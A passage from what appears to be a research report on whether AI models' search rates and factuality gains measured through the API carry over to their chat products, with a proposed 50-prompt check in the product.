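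Search rates carry over from the API to the product even less well. Claude searched on 82.5% of the prompts in the API test, the highest share of the four models. In the donated conversations, only about 2.6% of Claude's turns included a search, the lowest share of the four products. Much of this contrast comes from the prompts, because half of those in the API test had triggered a search in ChatGPT. The conversations also include follow-up messages and older models, whereas the API test used only opening messages and one recent model per company. Even so, the contrast is large enough to make an API search rate unreliable for predicting a product's.

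This matters most for the effect of access, which depends on how often the model searches. At the 6% search rate in the ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality gain of 0.10 would shrink to about 0.04, even if each search helped as much as in the API test. The effect of use is more likely to carry over if the product uses a similar search engine and searches on similar questions. Large gains on recent facts should also carry over, because a system prompt can't supply last week's news.

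A small check in the chat product can catch the worst mismatches with the API test. An experimenter can enter 50 of the test prompts, each in a new conversation with personalization off, and record whether the product searches and what it answers. If the product allows it, the experimenter can repeat the prompts with search off. Fifty prompts are too few to measure a small gain from search, but they are enough to detect a large difference in how often search is used, such as 10% of prompts in the product and 80% in the API test.
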